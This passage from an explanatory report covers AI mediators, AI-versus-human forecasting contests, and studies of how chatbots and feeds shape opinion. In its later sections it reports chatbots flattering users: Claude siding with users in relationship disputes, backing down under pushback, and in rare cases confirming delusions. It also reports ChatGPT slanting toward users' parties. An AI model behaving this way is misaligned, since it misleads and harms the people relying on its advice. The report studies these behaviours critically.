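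Each side had divided 100 points among its aims, so the researchers could score it by adding up the points for the aims it achieved. The buyer put 57 points on a refund and 16 on having the seller's review withdrawn. A seller might put 60 points on having the buyer's review withdrawn. If that seller gives a full refund and both reviews are withdrawn, the buyer scores 73 and the seller 60. If either walks away, both score nothing.

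The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, which makes such trades possible, deals were worth more in total with the AI than with a human mediator, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The dispute ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators didn't detectably help, so they are a weak standard for judging the AI.

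Points also measure only what the two parties want, so two companies that agreed to fix prices would get an excellent score. For public decisions, a better test would give groups questions with known answers, or follow their choices to see how they turned out. Zaghouani cites a benchmark that scores answers, but its deliberators are all AI models. In that benchmark, selecting the best of several separate answers did six times better than the best method of deliberation, so more discussion isn't always an improvement.

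### Accepting defeat and agreeing to take part

A good decision achieves little if its opponents refuse to accept it. Political scientists call this acceptance *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, some participants spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that arranged other people by their predicted support for the proposal and played recordings of their experiences. All participants then learned that the vote had gone against them.

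The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the top quarter. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34 standard deviations, and that increase could be due to chance. Opinions on the proposals hardly changed. People who had been interviewed felt more heard, but the display raised their trust less. The researchers suspect that these participants had invested more in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

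The decisions were simulated, so losing had no real consequences. To put every participant on the losing side, the researchers chose which people appeared in the display so that the crowd seemed to favour the announced result. Participants came to trust a process rigged against them. A government could use the same kind of display to win acceptance for an unfair decision. The experiment also didn't test whether recordings that people had collected and arranged would work as well.

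Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, but real consultations need people to turn up. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, gave 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in an online debate, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Each description said, at random, that either AI or people would do the task. When it said people, 47.4% were willing to take part and 56.9% expected a good-quality debate. When it said AI, the figures were 40.0% and 47.5%. Among those who had no interest in an AI-run debate, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

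This reluctance depended on respondents' attitudes to AI, but not on their attitudes to technology in general. An AI-run assembly could therefore invite a representative sample and still end up with too few people who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem if the subject were AI regulation. The respondents only read descriptions, and trying such a debate might change some minds. Tessler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones, but good experiences can only reassure people who agree to take part.

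### Who would pay, and who would decide

Much of the money for these experiments has so far come from an AI company and research funders. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and the US Air Force's research office helped fund Hale and Gratch's experiment. Public bodies are plausible customers, since Fulay and colleagues report that a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Habermas Machine's designers think that universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations could be among the most practical early users. Online marketplaces also have an obvious reason to pay for help settling disputes between buyers and sellers.

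Advertising would be a poor way to fund AI mediators. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that platforms that earn money from attention have an incentive to promote divisive material, while deliberation is slow and requires people to face views they dislike. But customers who pay directly can distort a mediator too. A council that wants to announce public support for its plans may prefer whichever product gets the highest endorsement, and companies competing for the contract would then train for endorsement. As with assistants that flatter their users, competition would reward quality only if buyers could tell a sound agreement from a popular one.

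No government made a binding decision with an AI mediator in any of these studies. DeepMind's citizens' assembly was a research exercise, Fulay and colleagues' results came from simulations, and Habermolt's debates were not binding. A public body may have used such a tool without researchers writing about it. Enríquez and colleagues want language models to help citizens inform themselves and discuss, but to be kept away from formal decisions. The Habermas Machine's designers leave open who should train and run a mediator, and whether people would still take part in good faith once the result mattered politically.

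## Forecasting contests between AI and people

Unlike the experiments with AI mediators, forecasting contests show who was right. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, and the organisers later score each forecast against the outcome. Flattering people can't improve a model's score, and the model can't have memorised outcomes that haven't happened yet.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure is the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in either case.

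Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% to sound more decisive, their expected score is a worse 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if they had said 50%.

Judging forecasters takes many questions because anyone can be lucky once. *Superforecasters* are the people with the best long-run records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

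### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, split into two halves that count equally. Software generates one half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples of these "market questions", such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

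In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning and settle on a probability. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one between them would arise by chance 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored too close to the superforecasters to tell which was more accurate.

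AI had caught up on the database questions in May, which is less surprising, because answering those well mostly requires looking up a lot of data. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. By 11 August it led by 76.6 to 75.6, according to the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Epoch AI explains that the scale runs from 0% (as wrong as possible) to 100% (perfect), and that an uninformed guess scores 50%.

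This comparison relies on forecasts that 39 superforecasters made once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had an outcome by August 2026. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

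A second complication is that forecasters can see a recent market price when they answer a market question. Dominus calculates that someone who copied this price would score 70.9. Cassi's system beats that score by less than six points, and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, beat it by less than five. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested.

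A market price is a collective human judgement, so these systems do well partly by reading and slightly improving a forecast that a crowd has already made. According to Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it in a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a fairer comparison, because people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that by mid-2027 AI would overtake its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their excellent records.

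In the spring 2026 contest, ten Pros answered 99 questions about events between January and May. Most were yes-or-no questions, some had numerical answers (such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April), and a few were multiple choice. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten bots with the best results on other questions.

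The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 50% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, has the latest standings:

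| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −0.26 is like the bots forecasting 49.9% where the Pros forecast 50%. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that big would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Any remaining difference is probably small, though this result doesn't prove the teams are equal. The bots closed most of the gap much sooner than the February projection implied.

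The best individual forecasters were still human. Pros took the top nine places in the spring, but only the top four in the summer. The spring bots did better than the Pros on questions about numbers and worse on the other two kinds, but Metaculus cautions that there were too few questions of each kind to conclude much.

Adding more bots made the team worse. The ten best scored −0.26 in the summer, and all 274 together scored −12.08, partly because the larger team included weaker forecasters. Similarity between the bots may also limit how much a bigger team can gain, as it did for the 101 voters who asked the same assistant. Among the outside bot makers who answered a survey about the spring contest, nine of the ten best-placed used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The maker of the eleventh-placed bot included xAI's Grok because its errors tended to differ from those of the other models. This is a small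 practical benefit of having rival developers, although Metaculus didn't test how much including Grok helped.

AI is now ahead of the wider public at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's maker, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that it had taken less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to develop. During the 2026 football World Cup, researchers at Trinity College Dublin asked fans and AI agents for the chances of a win, a loss or a draw in each match. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) gives interim scores, measured against the betting odds, of −158 for the AIs and −725 for the fans. Neither group beat the bookmakers, and people who had predicted more than half of the matches scored closer to the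 AIs.

### People with AI help

If people and AI make different mistakes, a person working with an AI might forecast better than either alone. One trial tested a version of this idea. Unanimous AI (2026), which sells software for group discussions, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked teams of 25 to 30 sports fans to predict 56 basketball games. The teams had five minutes to discuss each game. AI agents compared the fans' arguments and turned the discussion into a probability, but added no information of their own.

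The teams had to say which side would beat the *spread*, a handicap that bookmakers set to make the bet roughly even. They were right in about 35 games, or 62% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and a group whose true accuracy was 55%, which the company calls world-class, would do so about one time in six. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Unanimous AI's *Hyperconnected Teams Outperform Prediction Markets by 7 Points in Forecasting Accuracy* compares the teams with the prediction market Polymarket, so it leaves open whether an AI working alone would have done better than the fans.

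The human forecasters in the Metaculus results may already have used AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says top human forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis. If the Pros do so too, the summer contest compared AI alone with experts using AI, and the experts added too little for the combined forecasts of 10 of them to show a clear lead.

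The same forecaster used to think that AI lacked the feel for events that people get from living through them. He now thinks this matters less, because people often rely on judgement only when proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### What the contests leave out

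Contest questions have to be settled soon so that forecasts can be scored. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while a decision about a power station or a pension system depends on what happens over decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over several years, which would fit the objection that AI lags where feedback is slow. But competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

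The questions also differ from those that governments ask. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A minister is more likely to ask what will happen *if* the government adopts a policy, and even a perfect forecaster can give a misleading answer to that. Suppose severe and mild epidemics are equally common, and a government closes schools in 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones. The deaths in this invented example are as follows:

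| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Schools close | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Schools stay open | 14,000 | 3,000 |

Closing schools saves lives in both mild and severe epidemics. But schools mostly close in severe ones, so deaths average 9,200 when schools close and 4,100 when they stay open. A forecaster who correctly reported those two averages would make closures appear to increase deaths. The minister needs a *causal* forecast, which compares the two policies in the same epidemic.

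AI isn't yet known to be good at either kind of "if" question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. One way to get closer to a causal forecast is to split the question by every factor that might matter, such as how severe the epidemic is. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would be too much work for a person but not for an AI.

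Checking such forecasts is harder, since a country can't go back and try the other policy. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This gives them a right answer to score the AI's forecasts against, though a game is much simpler than a country.

AI progress is another weak spot, which matters for deciding how to regulate AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one. A single miss like this could be chance, since things with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, but forecasters have underestimated AI year after year, perhaps because they start from how fast things changed in the past.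 According to the experts Alexander consulted, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because it raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

Even an excellent forecast may change nothing. Prediction markets grew from millions to billions of dollars a month. Alexander had expected them to transform society, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* he asks why they hadn't by January 2026. Much of the money was bet on sport, which made up 81% of the volume on the American market Kalshi. There were serious markets too, including one that gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would be out of power by the end of the month, but news articles about the protests there didn't mention it. Another possible reason is that few officials would act differently on learning that the chance of an event was 20% instead of 40%. Ministers acted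 late on the second wave of Covid-19 even though they knew it was likely.

### Who pays for a good forecast

Forecasting is close to a market where competition rewards accuracy, because buyers can check a seller's record. Developers enter public contests, and a hobbyist can beat well-funded companies. Prices have also fallen sharply. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

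Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, one of Preseen's founders says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another founder turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months with the help of AI. Traders have good reason to keep such forecasts private, because a forecast that everybody has is worth nothing in the market. Their trades still reveal some of the information, since a trader who thinks an event is more likely than the price implies will buy, which pushes up the public price. But this only works in markets with enough money in them, and hardly anyone bets on whether a school-meals programme will work or a county's reservoirs will last.

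AI forecasting companies also have customers outside trading. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. In Boursorama's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir*, Preseen's co-founder says the company would rather sell forecasts than run its own fund, because decision-makers are potentially a much bigger market. These customers may well make better decisions with the forecasts, but they have no particular reason to publish them. A company that knows which regulation is coming can prepare for it, or lobby against it, before the public has heard of it.

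Some forecasts are public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with the AI systems' reasoning, next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, so anyone can later check who was right. Metaculus has also released a tool called Autocast, which Hanania describes using to ask about a war between the United States and China in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*. At a few dollars a question, a charity or a local newspaper could afford forecasts that no trader would pay for. Somebody would still have to do the less profitable work of writing questions precise enough to have clear answers, publishing the forecasts and tracking their accuracy for years.

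## Studies of chatbots and feeds in public use

Forecasting contests test AI on carefully worded questions that will later have an answer, but most people use chatbots more loosely. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites 2026 surveys by the Pew Research Center in which half of American adults had used a chatbot, a quarter used one daily, and 42% used them to search for information. At that scale, any consistent bias in the answers could affect what a country believes. In 2026 several writers argued that the bias was healthy.

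### Do chatbots pull people together?

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that make people's views of the world diverge from media that make them converge. The printing press let readers in the 16th century compare contradictory texts and helped to divide them. American network television brought people's views closer together. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Social media divides people again because each user sees a different selection of posts. Matthews thinks chatbots are more like network television, since a chatbot that knows nothing about its user answers everyone in much the same way.

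Matthews gives the example of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot dead in her car in Minneapolis. People on X argued about whether she had tried to run the officer over, and some asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok answered that she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers because these models learn from much the same text.

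The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams also sees chatbots as an unexpected form of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand at first hand, and wanted the bureaus to assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers.

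In Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), Eric Levitz argues that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information. Kotran explains that their most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers and bankers need answers they can rely on. This is plausible for a model's general knowledge, which every product built on the model shares. But consumer chatbots add their own instructions, search tools and memory of the user, and Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that they differ substantially from the models that programmers access directly. A company could therefore sell accurate answers to businesses while designing its consumer chatbot to please users instead.

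People can also come to agree on something false or one-sided. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for siding with the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in the South. Levitz says the network era helped the American government wage a war "in the name of lies".

Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that language models consistently changed the slant of posts on contested topics, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. If millions of people polish their posts with the same few models, opinion online could appear to converge without anyone changing their mind.

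John Burn-Murdoch put numbers on the hopeful view in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. James Rosen-Birch, who criticises the column in UnHerd (2026), describes the method:

1. Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the part of users, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of survey data. (MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* names the survey as the Cooperative Election Study.)
2. The simulated users discussed political subjects with each of the main chatbots.
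3. He averaged each simulated user's opening opinion with the chatbot's reply, giving the opinion a weight of 80% and the reply 20%.

He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. But much of this result comes from the third step, which moves each user 20% of the way towards the chatbot's answer. Suppose two users stand at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot answers both at 50. They move to 18 and 82, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot leans towards each user and answers at 30 and 70, the gap still shrinks to 72. The gap stays the same only if the chatbot agrees completely with both users, and widens only if its answers are more extreme than their views. The simulation could show how far chatbots adapt to a partisan, but the size of the effect depends on the 20% figure.

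Rosen-Birch objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cites for this figure doesn't support it. In that study, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), models instructed to persuade shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, a user 50 points away from a chatbot moves by 10 points, which would make an ordinary chat about as influential as a deliberate attempt at persuasion. Rosen-Birch adds that AI models playing users tend to be agreeable, and that the column ignores sycophancy.

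Some political scientists expect little change in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce their habits more than it changes them. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the political blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that Burn-Murdoch offers no evidence that social media is populist.

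### X's feed, switched on and off

There is now good experimental evidence about X. In 2023, the platform let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered those posts and added others from strangers. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X had no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

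About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed already. The researchers could therefore measure what happened when they switched the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it, and off for people who were used to it. These are the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed where they were:

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
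|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The algorithm seems to have changed opinions by changing whom people followed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Users who left it kept following the accounts they had already chosen, so they still saw posts from those accounts.

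Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%.

Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend partly on the preferences of a platform's owner. But they also cite earlier research which found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. A system that ranks posts by what holds people's attention may therefore acquire a political slant that nobody intended, much as a chatbot can start to flatter users because its developer gave their approval a little too much weight.

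The experiment only partly supports Burn-Murdoch's view of social media. The feed changed opinions and displaced professional news, but it had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. Other evidence does link feeds to hostility. Asia Times quotes a 2024 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts up or down people's feeds changed how those people felt about their opponents.

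The main results come from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen it over X's default, so they may react to algorithms differently from other users. The effects also seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. X may have changed its algorithm in the three years since then.

### Asking Grok

X is now also the most visible place where people use a chatbot to settle public arguments. Two 2026 studies, *Asking Grok* and *Fact-check?*, compare the chatbot Grok with Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. *Asking Grok* covers 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, mostly to check a claim or get more context. Only 7,745 of them (11%) overlapped with Community Notes.

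*Fact-check?* (2026) gives more detail on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check. Contributors had written no note on 84.4% of them, and only 968 posts, about 3%, displayed one. Grok answered 30,390 questions about the same posts. It was also faster, since only 55 of the 968 posts had displayed their note before somebody first asked Grok.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward Grok, because the sample includes only posts that somebody had asked Grok about and leaves out those that got a note but no question to Grok. Still, Grok clearly meets a need that Community Notes doesn't. It can also tell a doubtful reader that a post is true, which Community Notes mostly doesn't do. Posts that Grok judged true had received about half of all the likes in the sample. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts, but Community Notes exists to correct misleading ones.

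Counting answers doesn't show how many of them were right. A Community Note takes time to appear because people who usually disagree have to approve it, but their approval is some evidence that the note is fair. Grok is faster and needs nobody's approval, so its answers lack that evidence. When it told conservatives that Renee Good hadn't tried to run anyone over, they could dismiss the answer as biased, and nothing in it showed that anyone on their side accepted it. AI-written Community Notes could combine some of both advantages, because AI can draft them quickly but readers still have to approve them.

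Grok's owner can also change it at any time. Matthews is encouraged that a model trained by Musk's company doesn't share Musk's politics, but he also mentions that Grok once called itself "MechaHitler". A bad Community Note appears only if many people with different politics make the same mistake, whereas the company that runs the feed can make a bad change to Grok on its own, and that change affects every thread at once.

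### A million private conversations

Grok's replies on X are public, so people on both sides of an argument see the same answer. Most conversations with chatbots are private, and only the companies can study them in bulk. Anthropic has published two such studies of Claude, both using AI to classify conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Removing repeat users left about 639,000, and in about 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the requests for guidance, but by these figures they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

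In one common pattern, Claude agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In another, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users objected to what it had said, which fits the laboratory finding that post-trained models back down under pressure. Users objected most often in conversations about relationships.

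These rates are lower than some laboratory results might suggest, but the methods differ too much for a fair comparison. Another Claude model judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position and praised people in proportion to the merit of their ideas. The judge saw only the transcript, so if a user described a quarrel unfairly, it had the same unfair description as Claude.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often conversations with Claude could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. They used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. "Severe" distortion of beliefs meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

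Severe cases of this kind occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. In some severe cases, Claude told users in capital letters that it was "CONFIRMED" that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and the belief grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. Claude seldom invented anything itself.

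Milder problems were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. This fits the idea that paying customers keep a model accurate where they can quickly see its mistakes, although a model also has few occasions to judge the people in a user's life when it is helping with code.

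Besides the potential for harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, where users had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably underestimates, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

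Errors by the AI judge could push the estimates the other way. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. Severe conversations are so rare that a few false alarms make a large difference. If the judge wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate.

The finding most relevant to competition is that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. So the laboratory result that people reward flattery seems to hold among real users too, at least among those who rate conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and can supply the reward signal in post-training. Its developers had trained it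 to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes chose the response with more potential for distortion.

In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models changed over that year, but the kind of people who left ratings and how much they trusted AI may have changed too.

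### The 2026 midterms

In the last days before the American elections of November 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, twice with its memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from rival companies then rated how far each answer favoured the Democrats or the Republicans.

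With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, so a user would have had trouble noticing it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

This directly tests Matthews's assumption that chatbots tell everyone roughly the same thing, and on these questions it mostly held. But the researchers wrote the questions themselves, in neutral language. Someone who asks why the other party's candidate is so corrupt may get a more partisan answer than someone who asks where the candidates stand on corruption.

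Princeton CITP repeated the exercise with 167 users about a week after the vote. According to its *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), ChatGPT now named a better match for the user's stated priority in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. That doesn't prove bias, because one candidate may have promised more on a given priority, such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT's lean towards the user's own party was less clear than before.

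Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers about whom to vote for cited Democracy Works, an official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into it, but none did afterwards. OpenAI may have switched the source off, or ChatGPT may have stopped using it once the vote was over. Either way, OpenAI's decision to build in one source had shaped most of the pre-election answers to a politically sensitive question.

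Princeton CITP cites a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots wrote voter guides containing serious errors, and says that chatbots sometimes invent races or confuse candidates. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) describes a *Politico Magazine* article in which two news researchers say that leading chatbots cite partisan websites and present party talking points as neutral summaries.

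The disaster many people had feared didn't happen. Kotran, who had warned about it himself, cites a *New York Times* report that campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements. He also quotes a field report from Harvard's Ash Center, which found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters" as of late October. A search for standout stories will find a fake video that fools a whole county but miss thousands of slightly slanted chatbot answers.

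### Who uses chatbots, and instead of what

Survey estimates of how many American adults ask AI about elections vary with the wording of the question. Princeton CITP cites one survey that puts the figure at 8% and another that puts it at 40%. Because these people chose to ask, it is hard to tell how the answers affected them.

In a hypothetical country, half of adults are graduates. On some question, 80% of graduates and 50% of other adults accept the expert view. Chatbots are used by 60% of graduates and 20% of other adults, and never change anyone's mind. In a survey, 72.5% of chatbot users would accept the expert view, compared with 60% of non-users. Chatbots would seem to have made people better informed, but the gap would exist only because graduates use them more. Chatbots could look harmful in the same way if they attracted people who were already lonely or suspicious.

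The effect of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to look into political questions improved their knowledge, but only about as much as a web search. People who switch from web search to a chatbot may therefore save time but learn little more. Kotran's argument applies to people who use a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed, and they could gain more. Nobody has shown how many people do that, and those who ask Grok about a post on X are still reading the feed.

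People who ask a chatbot for personal advice might otherwise have asked a friend, a professional or nobody at all. A sycophantic answer about a marriage does more damage if it replaces frank advice than if it replaces equally sycophantic advice. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, and some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anybody's mind or whom people would have asked otherwise.

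Taking chatbots away from people for a few weeks might not reveal the chatbots' influence either. Switching off X's algorithm changed almost nothing, because users had already chosen whom to follow. People who have relied on an assistant for years may likewise keep the beliefs and habits they picked up from it, so researchers who found no change could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant had no influence.

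## What AI companies did under competitive pressure

Daily chatbot users seldom notice when a company changes how its chatbot behaves, but in April 2025 users noticed a change by OpenAI within two days. OpenAI then explained how the mistake had happened. Its explanation and press interviews with its staff show how the company weighed users' approval against other aims when they conflicted.

### The GPT-4o update

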